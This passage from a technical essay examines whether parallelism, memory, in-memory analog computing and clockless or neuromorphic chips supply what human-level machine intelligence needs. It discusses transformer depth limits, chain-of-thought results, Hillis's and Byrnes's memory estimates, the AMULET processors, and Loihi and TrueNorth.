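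Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that any equally parallel design would have similar limits, and called this the parallelism tradeoff. Their theorem concerns exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, so it doesn't prevent a real transformer from solving short cases. They also suggested, without evidence, that the limits might help learning by narrowing what a network can represent. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) strengthened the case by considering much higher precision than practical machines use, so extra precision alone is unlikely to remove the limit.

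### Writing out the steps

A transformer can get around the limit by generating a chain of thought, a series of intermediate results written as text before the answer. Each new token becomes part of the input to the next pass, so a fixed number of layers can support a chain of any length.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a transformer of constant depth that writes T intermediate tokens can imitate any circuit with T gates. Each token records the output of one gate. To produce it, attention fetches the gate's two inputs, and another part of the network calculates the output. Later steps can then read that output at the bottom layer, as if it had been part of the original question.

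Li and colleagues showed that a model gains no power beyond its previous complexity class if the number of steps it writes grows only as the logarithm of the input length, because a constant-depth circuit can try all the possible chains of steps at once. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) similarly found that a logarithmic chain adds little, while a chain as long as the input adds power on sequential problems.

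A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them, so Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on four artificial tasks. One was permutation composition, which means working out the combined effect of many successive reorderings of five objects. The models solved this task well with a chain of thought, but without it their accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing a number from one to five.

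The written steps also provide extra information during training, which might have explained the improvement. To check, the researchers trained other models to predict the same intermediate results but didn't let them write the results down and use them. These models did much worse on the hard tasks, especially when they had few layers. Li and colleagues also cite an earlier test by another group, in which a model that wrote only a row of dots before answering did no better than one that answered directly. The extra passes help when the model can use what it worked out in earlier ones.

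The permutation task is less serial than the paper's title suggests. Reorderings can be combined in pairs, just as numbers can be added in pairs, so a parallel machine could combine 1,024 of them in ten rounds. A network of fixed depth fails once the list is long enough, but the depth needed grows only slightly as the list gets longer.

Writing out steps can also be an inefficient way to get depth. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) compares chain of thought with a looped transformer, which feeds its internal results back through the same layers without turning them into text. The looped model can evaluate a whole level of a computation graph at once, so it needs about as many passes as the graph has levels (Brent's D), while a chain of thought evaluates one node at a time and needs about as many steps as the graph has nodes (Brent's W).

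### How often does depth matter?

Liu and colleagues use these results to predict that more parallel computation in AI will not be enough for many important problems in reasoning, decision-making and physical simulation. Progress, they argue, will require longer chains of computation, a view they call the serial scaling hypothesis. They recommend faster sequential hardware and designs with more recurrence, in which a network reuses its own results.

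Some of their evidence comes from control tasks. In a humanoid simulation, a network with 8 layers of 256 units did better than one with 4 layers of 4,096 units. They also cite mathematics tests in which one long chain of reasoning beat a majority vote among several shorter chains that used the same total number of tokens.

A large number of steps doesn't guarantee depth either. Diffusion models, often used to generate images, start from random noise and remove it over many steps. Liu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a diffusion model whose network is confined to TC0 can solve only problems in TC0, even with unlimited steps. They also note that image quality in one system stopped improving at about 300 steps.

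Liu and colleagues' claim that mathematical question answering is inherently serial is weaker, because it relies on a resemblance between grade-school word problems and the arithmetic version of the circuit value problem, which is P-complete. P-completeness describes how the difficulty of the hardest cases grows as the inputs get longer, but a typical word problem has only a few steps. They accept that a parallel method might solve most cases that occur in practice, or give good enough approximate answers.

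Direct replies to the hypothesis are hard to find, but research on predictable systems shows that parallel methods can sometimes speed up a process in which each state depends on the one before. If every step multiplies the state by a number and adds another, two successive steps combine into one step of the same form. A parallel machine can therefore combine the steps in pairs repeatedly and find the final state in a number of rounds logarithmic in the number of steps.

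This doesn't work directly for processes with nonlinear steps. *A Unifying Framework for Parallelizing Sequential Models with Linear Dynamical Systems* (2025) describes several methods that handle them by guessing the whole sequence of states, replacing the steps with simpler linear ones, solving the result in parallel and using the answer as a better guess. *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models* (2025) proves that how quickly the guesses improve depends on how predictable the process is. For predictable processes, *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) gives a worst-case time that grows as the square of the logarithm of the sequence length. Chaotic processes, in which small errors grow quickly, do not allow this. So a calculation that seems to need a million steps in a row may need far fewer, but a designer can't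 count on that.

Results from tests on language models are mixed. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) found problems about whether two points in a network are connected for which one long chain of thought is worth exponentially many short ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested how well Gemma 3, a Google language model, executes long tasks. At each turn, the researchers took a majority vote among many direct answers, matching the number of answers to the length of an average chain of thought. Voting helped only marginally and performed far worse than chain of thought. But the paper notes that parallel sampling is highly competitive in mathematics and common-sense reasoning.

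*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that, on three sets of mathematics problems with a budget of 16,000 tokens, running several separate chains of thought gave about 22% more accuracy than extending a single chain. This is decent evidence against always making the chain longer. But each separate chain was itself serial, so the result doesn't show that parallel chains can replace serial steps altogether. The most likely explanation for the mixed results is that a problem needs a certain number of serial steps, and once a model can take that many, further attempts are a better use of the budget than further steps.

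### More parts or faster parts

If each step takes t seconds, Brent's bound on the total time becomes t × (W/p + D). Doubling the number of processors halves only the W/p term, while doubling the speed of every processor halves the total time. Parallelism therefore helps greatly with recognising a scene, simulating a fluid or training on a large batch of examples, where W is far larger than D. It does little for a long argument in which every line depends on the one before. A machine as parallel as a brain, with parts as slow, would take a long time over such an argument, as people do.

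The formula also applies only to a computation that somebody has already specified, so extra processors don't supply the learning method that the strong reading lacks. They do more for the enabling reading, because researchers with a thousand machines can test a thousand learning rules at once, since the tests are independent. But if a promising rule needs long training in which each lesson builds on the last, the other 999 machines can't shorten that training.

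## How much memory is needed, and where must it sit?

A learning machine has to store what it learns, so it needs memory as well as processors. Estimates of how much memory a human-level machine would need differ by a factor of several million, mainly because some are based on how much a person has learned and others on the number of synapses available to store it.

### Counting what a person learns

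In 1988 Hillis wanted to estimate how much a person knows, because anyone building an intelligent machine would need to know how big to make it. He considered sampling people's knowledge, for example by testing them on random words from a dictionary. That gives only a lower bound, since people know many things that aren't in the dictionary. He also considered measuring how fast people learn. In experiments with random syllables, people memorised at most about one "chunk" a second, and he assumed that a chunk holds less than 100 bits. Someone who learned at that rate for sixteen hours a day and never forgot anything would know less than 50 billion bits at the age of twenty.

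Real learning seems to be much slower. Hillis knew of no evidence that people commit more than a few bits a second to long-term memory, even in famous feats of memorisation. He estimated 10^9 bits, plus or minus two orders of magnitude. The middle figure is only 125 megabytes, or about 2.4 bits for every waking second up to the age of twenty. In 1950, Turing also guessed about a billion binary digits.

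Vision is the weak point in this estimate. Hillis says the optic nerve receives information at more than a million times the rate of 100 bits a second. If the brain kept all of it, a twenty-year-old would have stored at least 4 × 10^16 bits, which is more than even generous estimates of what synapses can hold. So the brain must discard most of what the eyes send, but it could still keep far more than the syllable experiments suggest. Hillis also left out inherited knowledge and assumed a very compact encoding that he did not think practical for a working machine.

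In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes instead used the language model GPT-3 to estimate how much the cortex, the brain's outer layer, stores. He guessed that GPT-3 would fit into about 100 gigabytes (GB) after compression, and that it knew 100 times more than any person about subjects such as grammar, celebrity gossip and insects. A person's knowledge of such subjects would then take up about 1 GB. He assumed that a tenth of the cortex holds this knowledge, so the whole cortex would store about 10 GB. Spread over 100 trillion synapses, this is about a thousandth of a bit each.

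A reader then reminded Byrnes of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised 9,000 books. He reckoned that the books alone might take about 3 GB, and perhaps much more. In 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to 100 GB.

### Counting synapses

The other method multiplies the number of synapses by the number of bits each can hold. In *More than MACs*, Olin-Ammentorp (2025) assumes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses at 4.7 bits each and gets 59 to 590 terabytes (TB, each a thousand gigabytes).

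| Source | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Hillis | Knowledge acquired by a person | 0.125 GB, within a factor of 100 either way |
| Byrnes, 2023 | Information stored by an adult brain | Up to about 10 GB |
| Byrnes, revised 2024 | The same | Up to about 100 GB |
| A commenter on Byrnes's post | 68 trillion connections at one byte each | 68 TB |
| Olin-Ammentorp | Storage capacity of all synapses | 59 to 590 TB |

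Both kinds of estimate could be right, because a brain may need many synapses to store and use one piece of information. For example, each small patch of the visual cortex handles its own part of the scene and probably has to learn separately how to detect an edge, whereas a computer can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere. A synapse also takes part in calculations, so if a thousand calculations need the same fact, the brain may need a thousand synapses for it. Hillis therefore treated the synapse count as an upper bound.

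Spare capacity may also help with learning. Byrnes later said he had been wrong not to distinguish useful information from the capacity to store it. He now suspects that the cortex keeps track of a huge number of unlikely hypotheses in case evidence builds up for one of them. If he is right, a machine needs more memory while it is becoming intelligent than it does afterwards. This would fit the experience of AI engineers, who often get better results by training a large network and then compressing it than by training a small one.

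One commenter on the post also objected that Byrnes had assumed his conclusion by supposing that a 2022 language model already stored everything human-level language requires. Byrnes asked what the extra hundreds or thousands of gigabytes would contain, since existing models for speech, images and robot movement seemed to fit into less than a gigabyte each.

Another commenter argued that fast circuits are never compact. A table of precomputed answers takes up more space than a formula but gives each answer sooner, and the brain may likewise use more space to gain speed. Byrnes doubted this because, by his rough estimate, GPT-3 needed about a tenth as many operations as the brain for comparable thinking. The commenter estimated that the two needed roughly the same number, and added that the brain learned from perhaps a hundredth as much data.

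The commenter who proposed 68 TB assumed that a machine would copy the brain connection by connection. Byrnes replied that programmers could find a different way to do the same job. But nobody has shown that a general learner can work with 10 or 100 GB, so the lower figures are best read as estimates of the memory needed to store what a mind knows once it has finished learning. A machine that has to learn from experience could need much more.

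Even 590 TB would fit on about thirty 20 TB hard disks, but storage capacity alone doesn't produce intelligence. The disks would also deliver their contents to a processor far too slowly for a machine that needed all of them many times a second.

### The trip from memory to processor

Fetching numbers from memory can take far more energy than calculating with them. By widely used engineering estimates, adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 0.1 picojoules (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule), while one access to memory on a separate chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules. This ratio of more than ten thousand to one somewhat exaggerates the problem for neural networks, because one access can fetch several weights. Comparing the energy used per weight is fairer.

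Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying a list of inputs (a vector) by a grid of weights (a matrix). To compute each output, the network multiplies every input by a separate weight and adds the results. With 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the grid has about 16.8 million weights, and the calculation uses each one exactly once.

If each weight has 16 bits, multiplying it by an input and adding the product to a total takes about 1.2 picojoules. *SMART-AIMC* (2026) models HBM2, a fast type of memory that sits in the same package as the processor, as using 3.97 picojoules per bit, so fetching the weight takes about 64 picojoules. For the whole grid, the arithmetic takes about 20 microjoules and the fetching more than 1,000. The inputs and outputs add little energy, since there are only 8,192 of them.

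Fetching weights from memory also takes time. A model with 10 billion one-byte weights occupies 10 GB, and an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU, can read up to 3.3 TB a second from its memory, so reading every weight once takes about 3 milliseconds. If the model needs all its weights for each token, then however fast the GPU does arithmetic, it can produce at most about 330 tokens a second for one user, which is still about fifty times as fast as people talk.

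Companies that run language models save energy by batching, or processing many users' requests together. If the processor fetches a weight once and uses it for 64 requests, the fetching energy per request falls from 64 picojoules to about 1, roughly what the arithmetic uses. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that a person's brain uses about 6 joules for each word of conversation, and finds that language models on ordinary GPUs use less. The comparison understates the brain's efficiency a bit, because the same energy also supports sight, hearing and keeping the body alive. The GPU result also depends on batching, which makes each user wait longer and would not help a robot that has only its own next decision to make.

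Byrnes thinks ordinary memory is fast enough. A 2023 gaming GPU could read 1,000 GB a second, enough to go through 10 GB of memories a hundred times. He doubts that thinking requires even that much, because people often need a reminder before they recall something, which suggests that most memories are inactive at any moment. His revised figure of 100 GB leaves less margin, since it would not fit on the card and could be read only ten times a second. One commenter calculated that a brain-sized circuit would need about a hundred such cards for bandwidth alone. That would be expensive for one robot, but it isn't a fundamental obstacle.

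### Computing inside the memory

In-memory computing avoids most of the fetching by doing the computation where the weights are stored. The usual device is a crossbar, a grid of wires with a small component at each crossing. The component might be a memristor or a piece of phase-change material, which conducts well when its atoms form a crystal and badly when they are disordered. The component's conductance, or how easily current flows through it, represents the weight.

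The calculation then uses two laws of physics, as Mannocci, Larelli and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving high precision in analog in-memory computing systems*, explain. The circuit applies each input as a voltage on its own wire. By Ohm's law, the current through a component equals the voltage times the conductance, so each component performs one multiplication. By Kirchhoff's law, the currents that flow into a shared output wire add up. If **v** is the list of voltages and **G** the grid of conductances, the list of output currents is

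**i** = **Gv**.

Suppose the inputs are 0.1 and 0.2 volts, and the conductances leading to one output wire are 10 and 20 microsiemens. The components pass 1 and 4 microamps, and the wire carries the sum, 5 microamps. A larger grid produces all its outputs at once, while a processor doing one multiplication at a time would need steps proportional to the square of the grid's width. Since a conductance can't be negative, designers often represent a weight as the difference between two conductances.

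A converter turns each digital input into a voltage, and another turns each output current back into a digital number. One 8-bit output conversion takes about 1.9 picojoules in the energy model that *SimSkip* (2026) uses. In a grid with 256 rows, that conversion covers 256 multiplications, so it adds less than a hundredth of a picojoule to each. Larger grids use even less conversion energy per multiplication because the number of components grows with the square of the grid's width, while the number of converters grows only in proportion to the width, as *Design Space Exploration for ReRAM-based Architectures to Address Scaling Non-idealities* (2026) points out. But larger grids also have longer wires, whose resistance reduces the voltage that reaches the far components.

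### Precision, drift and writing

The savings shrink quickly when an application needs precise answers. In circuits where noise sets the limit, each extra bit of converter resolution roughly quadruples the power needed, according to *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026), so going from 4 bits to 8 would take about 256 times as much. *A Reconfigurable Computing In-Memory Macro with Charge-sharing-based Weighted Accumulator* (2026) reports a similar loss of efficiency for a whole array. The array performs 1,023 trillion operations per joule with 1-bit inputs and outputs and 2-bit weights, but only 8.4 trillion with 7-bit inputs and outputs and 4-bit weights.

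*ReCIM-HD* (2026) reports measurements on a finished chip that trades energy efficiency for accuracy. When the chip did all its work in analogue memory, it was about 124 times more energy-efficient than fully digital processing, but less accurate. Moving the most important 10% of the calculation to digital circuits improved accuracy by between 1.9% and 8.5%, but reduced the efficiency advantage to about 9 times.

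Comparisons with GPUs are closer. IBM's HERMES chip performs 2.48 trillion operations per joule in high-precision mode and 9.76 trillion in low-precision mode, compared with 5.65 trillion for Nvidia's H100, according to figures collected in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026). HERMES uses an older manufacturing process, so these figures probably understate what the approach could do. But studies of complete systems have projected gains of 40 to 140 times over the A100, the H100's predecessor, and HERMES is far short of that.

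Errors also change with time. In *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, Karfakis and Gupta (2026) simulated Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion weights, on memristor-type arrays with 6-bit output converters. One day after the weights were written, its average accuracy on a set of tests had fallen from 74.4% to 27.0%. This fits the finding in *Analog Foundation Models* (2025) that off-the-shelf language models on such hardware perform worse than digital models with 4-bit weights.

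Karfakis and Gupta then restored the accuracy to 72.2% in simulation, without retraining the model. A few very large values had been forcing the hardware to represent all the others coarsely. They stored mixtures of the original weights in the arrays, which spread the large values out, and used digital circuits to reverse the mixing afterwards. The model still needed digital hardware for the products inside attention, because both sets of numbers being multiplied change with every input, so there are no fixed weights to store.

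Better components also help. *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (Syed, Coccia and colleagues at IBM, 2026) describes an array of 10 by 8 phase-change devices with a measured precision of more than 5 bits on complete matrix-vector products, compared with the usual 3 or 4 for such memories. The conductance of these devices falls slowly after writing, roughly as t^(−ν), where t is the time since writing and ν is the drift coefficient. In one version of the device the median ν was 0.006, which implies that conductance falls by about 10% between one second and one year after writing. A circuit can correct much of this loss by scaling up all its outputs, but not the part that differs from device to device.

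Writing is slower than reading. To set a weight, the circuit sends a pulse, measures the conductance and repeats until the value is close enough. In Syed and colleagues' devices, a pulse that raises the conductance takes about 900 nanoseconds. The devices survived a million write cycles in a test, which they consider ample for a network that rarely changes. But a synapse that changed once a second would reach a million changes in less than twelve days.

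*Update Disturbance‐Resilient Analog ReRAM Crossbar Arrays for In‐Memory Deep Learning Accelerators* notes that existing in-memory chips for running networks, which compute where they store data, do not yet support training, and that developers train the networks on separate digital processors. This is a serious limitation if the proposal is read as requiring the machine to learn from plenty of experience.

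Size is another obstacle. IBM Research describes a chip with 64 arrays of 256 by 256 cells, or about 4.2 million weights. At one weight per synapse, matching 10^14 synapses would take about 24 million of these chips. Denser chips exist, but some use several devices per weight. In *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription*, a speech model with 45 million weights took up more than 140 million phase-change devices.

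### Universal, but blank

These points concern speed, energy and size, but memory may also determine what a system can compute. Garrison (2024) argues in *Memory makes computation universal, remember?* that a system can carry out any computation if it keeps a current state that it repeatedly updates and has reliable access to its earlier states in the correct order.

His proof shows how such a system can imitate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape and can run any program written there. The system stores the machine's internal state, its position on the tape, the symbol at that position and the number of steps so far. It also records every symbol the machine writes, along with where and when.

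1. The system looks up the machine's rule for the current state and symbol. The rule gives a new state, a symbol to write and a direction to move.
2. It adds the new symbol to the history and moves to the next position.
3. It searches the history for the latest symbol written at that position, and treats it as the current one.

If position 7 received a 0 at step 12 and a 1 at step 30, the system reads a 1 there at step 40, as the real machine would. If the system and the machine agree at one step, they also agree at the next, so they agree throughout. Garrison calculates that the extra time and space grow only logarithmically.

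The proof works if the system can carry out the machine's rules, but memory alone does not give it that ability. A tape recorder, for example, preserves an ordered history but can't look up a rule. Garrison's own example also needs more than memory. He describes a simple unit that checks whether a number is greater than zero, and says that with memory it could count by repeatedly adding one to a running total. Something else would have to do the adding, because the unit can only compare numbers with zero.

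Garrison also claims that the two abilities are necessary for universal computation, but he proves only that they are sufficient. Reliable access to every earlier state can't be necessary, because a Turing machine overwrites its tape and may have no way to recover what it erased. Rule 110, which he cites as a minimal universal system, needs only the current row of cells to compute the next.

Even if a system meets his conditions and has as much memory as it needs, that only makes it universal, meaning that it can run any program someone gives it. A new computer with nothing installed has the same ability, apart from its finite memory, and nobody would call it intelligent. Garrison also cites a proof that a single type of processor instruction, which only copies data from place to place, is enough for universality. The need for a program is even clearer in Rule 110. If every cell starts at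 0, every later row is also all zeros. To make it compute anything, someone has to encode a program in the starting row, and any intelligence it showed would depend on that program.

Garrison's account of language models also depends on more than memory. He thinks they learned steps of reasoning from vast amounts of human writing, and that memory lets them apply those steps in sequence. As evidence, he cites 2024 results on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles, where accuracy rose from 5–14% with direct prompting to 55.5% with further training during the test. But further training changes what a model computes as well as what it stores, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of memory. His explanation fits the learning reading, because the models first had to learn which steps to take.

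The theorem doesn't depend on where the memory sits, either. A system that kept its history on magnetic tape in another building would still be universal, though extremely slow.

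## What changes when the clock is removed?

A chip's logic circuits combine the values on some wires to produce new values on others. Signals take different routes through the circuit, so an output can flicker through several wrong values before it settles. In a clocked chip, this does no harm as long as every signal settles before the next tick of the clock. Storage cells called registers hold the inputs steady between ticks, and at each tick they store whatever values have arrived.

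The ticks therefore have to be far enough apart for the slowest signal to arrive. Shams, Ebergen and Elmasry explain in *Asynchronous Circuits* that the interval must also cover differences in when the tick reaches different parts of the chip, plus a safety margin for variations in manufacture, temperature and voltage. Much of this time can go unused. For example, adding 1 to the binary number 0111 sends a carry all the way to the last column, while adding 1 to 0100 produces no carry. Long carries are rare, but a clocked adder usually allows time for one at every tick. The clock also uses energy to drive every register at every tick, including those with nothing new to store.

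### Replacing the tick with a handshake

In a clockless chip, each circuit coordinates only with the circuits it exchanges data with. The most popular method is the four-phase handshake.

1. The sender puts data on its wires and raises the voltage on a request wire.
2. The receiver stores the data and raises the voltage on an acknowledge wire.
3. The sender lowers the request wire.
4. The receiver lowers the acknowledge wire, and both are ready for the next item.

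Steps 3 and 4 only reset the wires, which takes time and energy. A two-phase handshake avoids this by treating every change of voltage, up or down, as a signal, but it needs more complicated circuits. The University of Manchester's AMULET1, a clockless version of the commercial ARM processor, used two-phase handshakes. *AMULET2e* (Garside, 1996) reported that these handshakes had made AMULET1's storage cells slower and more complicated, so the team switched to four phases for the next chip.

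A receiver also needs a signal that all the data have arrived. Bundled-data circuits use one wire per bit and delay the request long enough for the data to arrive first. If the delay is too short, the receiver stores the wrong values. A fixed delay has to cover the slowest case, as a clock period does. To address this in its adder, the Manchester team routed the delay along the carry chain, so that a typical addition could finish early.

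Delay-insensitive circuits work correctly however long their gates and wires take. They often use dual-rail coding, which gives each bit two wires. While both wires are low, the bit has not arrived. A high voltage on one wire means 0 and on the other means 1, so the data are complete once every pair has a high wire. Sending 32 bits this way takes 65 wires, 64 for data and one for acknowledgment, compared with 34 for bundled data.

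In *An ASIC Design Flow for High-Level Synthesis of Asynchronous Circuits*, Warunjikar and Desai (2026) chose bundled data because dual-rail coding uses a lot of energy and chip area. They also cite a proof that very few circuits can be completely delay-insensitive. Designers get around this by assuming that a signal reaches both ends of a split wire at about the same time. With that assumption, they can build a circuit for anything a Turing machine can compute, which is also the limit for clocked computers.

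### Speed, power and area

Sutherland and Ebergen (2002), in *Computers without Clocks*, argued that clockless chips improve performance by letting each circuit run as fast as it can. Suppose 99 additions in 100 take 1 nanosecond and the other takes 3. A clock that allows for the slow case ticks every 3 nanoseconds, but a clockless adder that detects when it has finished takes 1.02 nanoseconds on average. The clockless adder is still about twice as fast if handshaking between circuits adds half a nanosecond per addition, but it loses its advantage if handshaking adds 2 nanoseconds.

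Both outcomes occur in practice. Shams and colleagues cite a clockless divider that was twice as fast as its clocked counterpart, but they found few other concrete examples, because the extra control circuits often cancel the gain. AMULET1 allows an unusually direct comparison, since the team built it with the same generation of manufacturing technology as a clocked ARM6. Garside gives these test results:

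| | AMULET1, clockless | ARM6, clocked |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on a standard test (thousand Dhrystones per second) | 20.5 | 31 |
| Power (milliwatts) | 125 | 148 |
| Million instructions per second per watt | 77 | 120 |
| Transistors | 58,374 | 33,494 |
| Multiplication time per bit (nanoseconds) | 5.3 | 25 |

The clockless AMULET1 multiplied almost five times faster than the clocked ARM6, thanks to a special clockless multiplier, but overall it ran at two thirds of the speed, used about 56% more energy per instruction and took up twice the area. The APT group's *The AMULET1 microprocessor* attributes only about a fifth of the extra area to the clockless control circuits, and much of the rest to a more elaborate design. The comparison favors ARM6 a little, because it was the fourth generation of its line and AMULET1 was a first attempt.

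The next chip, AMULET2e, didn't close the gap. Simulations run before it was manufactured put it at 38 million instructions per second, compared with 80 million for the clocked ARM810. *AMULET3*, by Furber, Edwards and Garside, reports 100 million instructions per second for the third chip and describes it as competitive with clocked designs in performance, area and power. *A Comparative Power Analysis of an Asynchronous Processor*, by Efthymiou, Garside and Temple, found it at least as energy-efficient as its clocked contemporary. So by its own account, the Manchester group had roughly caught up with clocked processors after ten years of work.

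Later chips produced some larger gains. ARM and its partner Handshake Solutions measured a clockless processor, the ARM996HS, using 35% as much power as a similar clocked one, according to Microprocessor Report's *Can ARM Beat the Clock?* (2006). In *Design and test of high-speed asynchronous circuits*, Roncken and Sutherland (2023) measured up to 6 billion data items per second on each path of the Weaver, a switch that connects eight inputs to eight outputs. They put this at about twice the typical speed of a clocked system. But the Weaver only moves data, and they did not build a clocked version for comparison.

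Clockless circuits have their clearest advantage when idle. Warunjikar and Desai designed several clockless encryption circuits that, in detailed simulations, used about 2,000 times less power when idle than when working. Because this compares two states of the same circuits, it doesn't show a 2,000-fold saving over clocked hardware. Engineers can also switch off the clock or power supply in unused parts of a clocked chip, although those parts then take time to restart. The saving matters most for devices that spend most of their time waiting, such as medical implants and remote sensors. It could also matter for a brain-like machine whose neurons seldom fire.

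These improvements are useful, but the processor results range from a moderate loss to a roughly threefold saving in power. Even the largest saving is tiny compared with the factor of 150 million by which Kurzweil thought the computers of 1992 fell short of the brain.

### Tools and testing

Removing the clock brings these gains but makes chips much harder to design correctly. Without a clock, a circuit can mistake a brief wrong value for real data. *Article Concerning The AMULET Group* (PowerPC News, 1994) explains that a designer can prevent this by adding a couple of transistors to a gate, but that ordinary design software would delete them as redundant. A badly designed chip can also deadlock, with one part waiting for data that another will never send. Simulations can't rule this out, because they only test the cases somebody tried. But when a clockless chip freezes, it's easy to see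 where the problem is, which was one consolation for the Manchester team.

Finished clockless chips are also hard to test. Engineers test a clocked chip by stopping it at a tick and reading out its registers, and in 1996 Garside listed the lack of an equivalent for clockless chips as an unsolved problem. One solution, used in the Weaver, is to give each action in the circuit its own "go" signal, so that a tester can start or stop each action separately.

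Timing can also vary from run to run. A processor usually fetches instructions before it knows whether it will need them. In a clocked processor, the number it fetches too early is predictable, but *SAMIPS* (2024) explains that in a clockless one it depends on exactly when the program branches. To keep this variation from changing the results, the clockless processor labels instructions with a "colour", changes the colour at each branch and discards any instruction with the old one. The APT group notes that AMULET1 can fetch a different number of instructions each time but always executes the same ones.

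Sutherland nonetheless told a 2002 conference that a shift to clockless design was "inevitable" (EE Times, *Keynoter sees asynchronous future for digital designs*, 2002). He admitted that design tools were lacking and real examples few. Twenty-four years later, Warunjikar and Desai still describe the tools as limited, and they had to adjust some of their circuits' delays by hand. Clockless chips might look much better if they had received the same investment as clocked ones.

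### Neuromorphic chips keep time steps

The best-known neuromorphic chips combine clocked and clockless operation, though people often call such chips clockless. TrueNorth, which came out of IBM's part in the SyNAPSE programme, has fully asynchronous digital circuits, but a global clock advances its neurons in one-millisecond steps, as *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015) describes. Within each step, the chip updates neurons and delivers spikes without a clock. Because the steps are discrete, a software simulator can match the chip exactly, and *Conversion of Artificial Recurrent Neural Networks to Spiking Neural Networks* (2016) reports that IBM's simulator does.

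Intel's Loihi has no fixed tick, but it still works in steps. When a core finishes its work for a step, it exchanges messages with its neighbours, and no core starts the next step until all have finished. Engineers call this barrier synchronisation. *Neuromorphic Nearest-Neighbor Search Using Intel's Pohoiki Springs* (2020) explains that the real time a step takes can therefore vary with the amount of work it involves. The second version of the chip keeps the scheme, according to *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025).

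The barrier brings back some of the waiting that a clock imposes. *A Compute and Communication Runtime Model for Loihi 2* (2026) estimates the length of a step from the busiest core or the busiest link, whichever takes longer, and adds the time needed to synchronise. The other cores have to wait, but only for the slowest core in that step, whereas a clocked circuit has to allow for the slowest case that could ever occur.

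SpiNNaker, another Manchester machine, uses ordinary clocked ARM cores, and an asynchronous network carries the spikes between them. Engineers call this arrangement globally asynchronous, locally synchronous.

The brain has rhythms, but no known signal times the whole brain the way a clock fixes the exact moment when every register changes. In a brain rhythm, large groups of neurons become more and less active together, some a few times a second and others dozens of times. Neurons are more likely to fire at some points in the cycle, but they can fire at any point. Different regions can also have different rhythms at the same moment, and the frequencies drift.

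So TrueNorth and Loihi are less like the brain in this respect than you might expect from their asynchronous circuits, and we can't learn much about clocklessness by itself from their successes and failures.

### When timing changes the answer

Removing the clock can matter more in a network of neurons than in an ordinary processor, because the order in which units update can affect the result. For example, two units, A and B, might each have the value +1 or −1. A connection of weight +1 joins them in both directions, so each receives the other's value as its input. When a unit updates, it becomes +1 if its input is positive and −1 if its input is negative.

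A starts at +1 and B at −1. If both update together, each copies the other's old value, so the pair becomes (−1, +1). The next update returns it to (+1, −1), and the units keep swapping forever.

If A and B update one at a time and A goes first, A copies B and becomes −1. The pair is then at (−1, −1), and B already matches A, so nothing changes again. If B goes first, the pair settles at (+1, +1).

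A short calculation shows why larger networks also settle. Let sᵢ be the value of unit i and wᵢⱼ the weight between units i and j. Suppose each weight is the same in both directions and no unit is connected to itself. Define

E = −Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ,

where the sum counts each pair once. The input to unit i is hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ, so the part of E that involves this unit is −sᵢhᵢ. A unit changes only when its value has the opposite sign to its input, and the change reduces E by 2|hᵢ|. In the example, E falls from +1 to −1. Since E falls with every change and the network has only a finite number of states, the changes must stop. When several units change together this argument fails, because each responds to inputs that the others are changing at the same moment.

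Networks of this kind, called Hopfield networks, can store memories as the states in which they settle. A clocked chip settles just as reliably as clockless hardware if it updates A on odd ticks and B on even ones, or updates a randomly chosen unit at each tick.

Removing the clock also doesn't guarantee that the units will settle. Suppose each unit's output takes a microsecond to reach the other. Both units can then respond to old values and change before either receives the other's new one. In an idealised circuit with equal delays, they keep swapping every microsecond, even without a clock. A real circuit would probably settle eventually, because small differences in the delays would upset the pattern. Still, the network settles because of the rule that a unit acts only on up-to-date inputs, and an engineer can build that rule into hardware with or without a clock.

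Updating one at a time isn't always better. If the task were to exchange the two values, updating both together would do it in one step, while updating one at a time would overwrite one value before it was copied.

### Information in the timing of spikes

The best argument that removing the clock matters is that neurons may use the exact times of their spikes, and a machine with discrete steps could lose some of that information. Suppose a neuron responds only when two spikes arrive within a tenth of a millisecond of each other. On a chip with one-millisecond steps, spikes 0.9 milliseconds apart can fall in the same step and look simultaneous, while spikes 0.05 milliseconds apart can fall in different steps and look separate.

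*Scalable neuromorphic computing from autonomous spiking dynamics in a clockless reconfigurable chip* (Oliveira Gomes and Rontani, 2026) gives this reply some support. It describes a clockless spiking network built on an FPGA, a commercial chip whose logic circuits users can reconfigure. Each neuron adds one to its count for an excitatory spike, subtracts one for an inhibitory spike, and fires when the count reaches a threshold. The spikes last about 2 nanoseconds and can occur at any time.

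One test used a network of 196 neurons to identify recordings of people saying the digits zero to nine in English and German, already converted into spikes. The connections inside the network were fixed. The only part that learned was a simple classifier, which ran on an ordinary computer and used how often and when each neuron fired. It identified 84.5% of the test recordings correctly, where guessing would get 5%. The best analogue hardware listed for comparison reached 87.5%, and the best software spiking network reached 96.3%. One of the classifier's settings appears to have been chosen by its score on the test recordings, which may have raised the result a little.

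Energy use was more impressive. In simulation, the network drew 192 milliwatts and used about 2 microjoules per recording. Oliveira Gomes and Rontani compare this with 230 microjoules for a conventional digital network on an FPGA. But the figure for their own network leaves out the circuits that feed in the spikes and record the output. They also ran the network about 200,000 times faster than real time, which reduces the energy spent on each recording.

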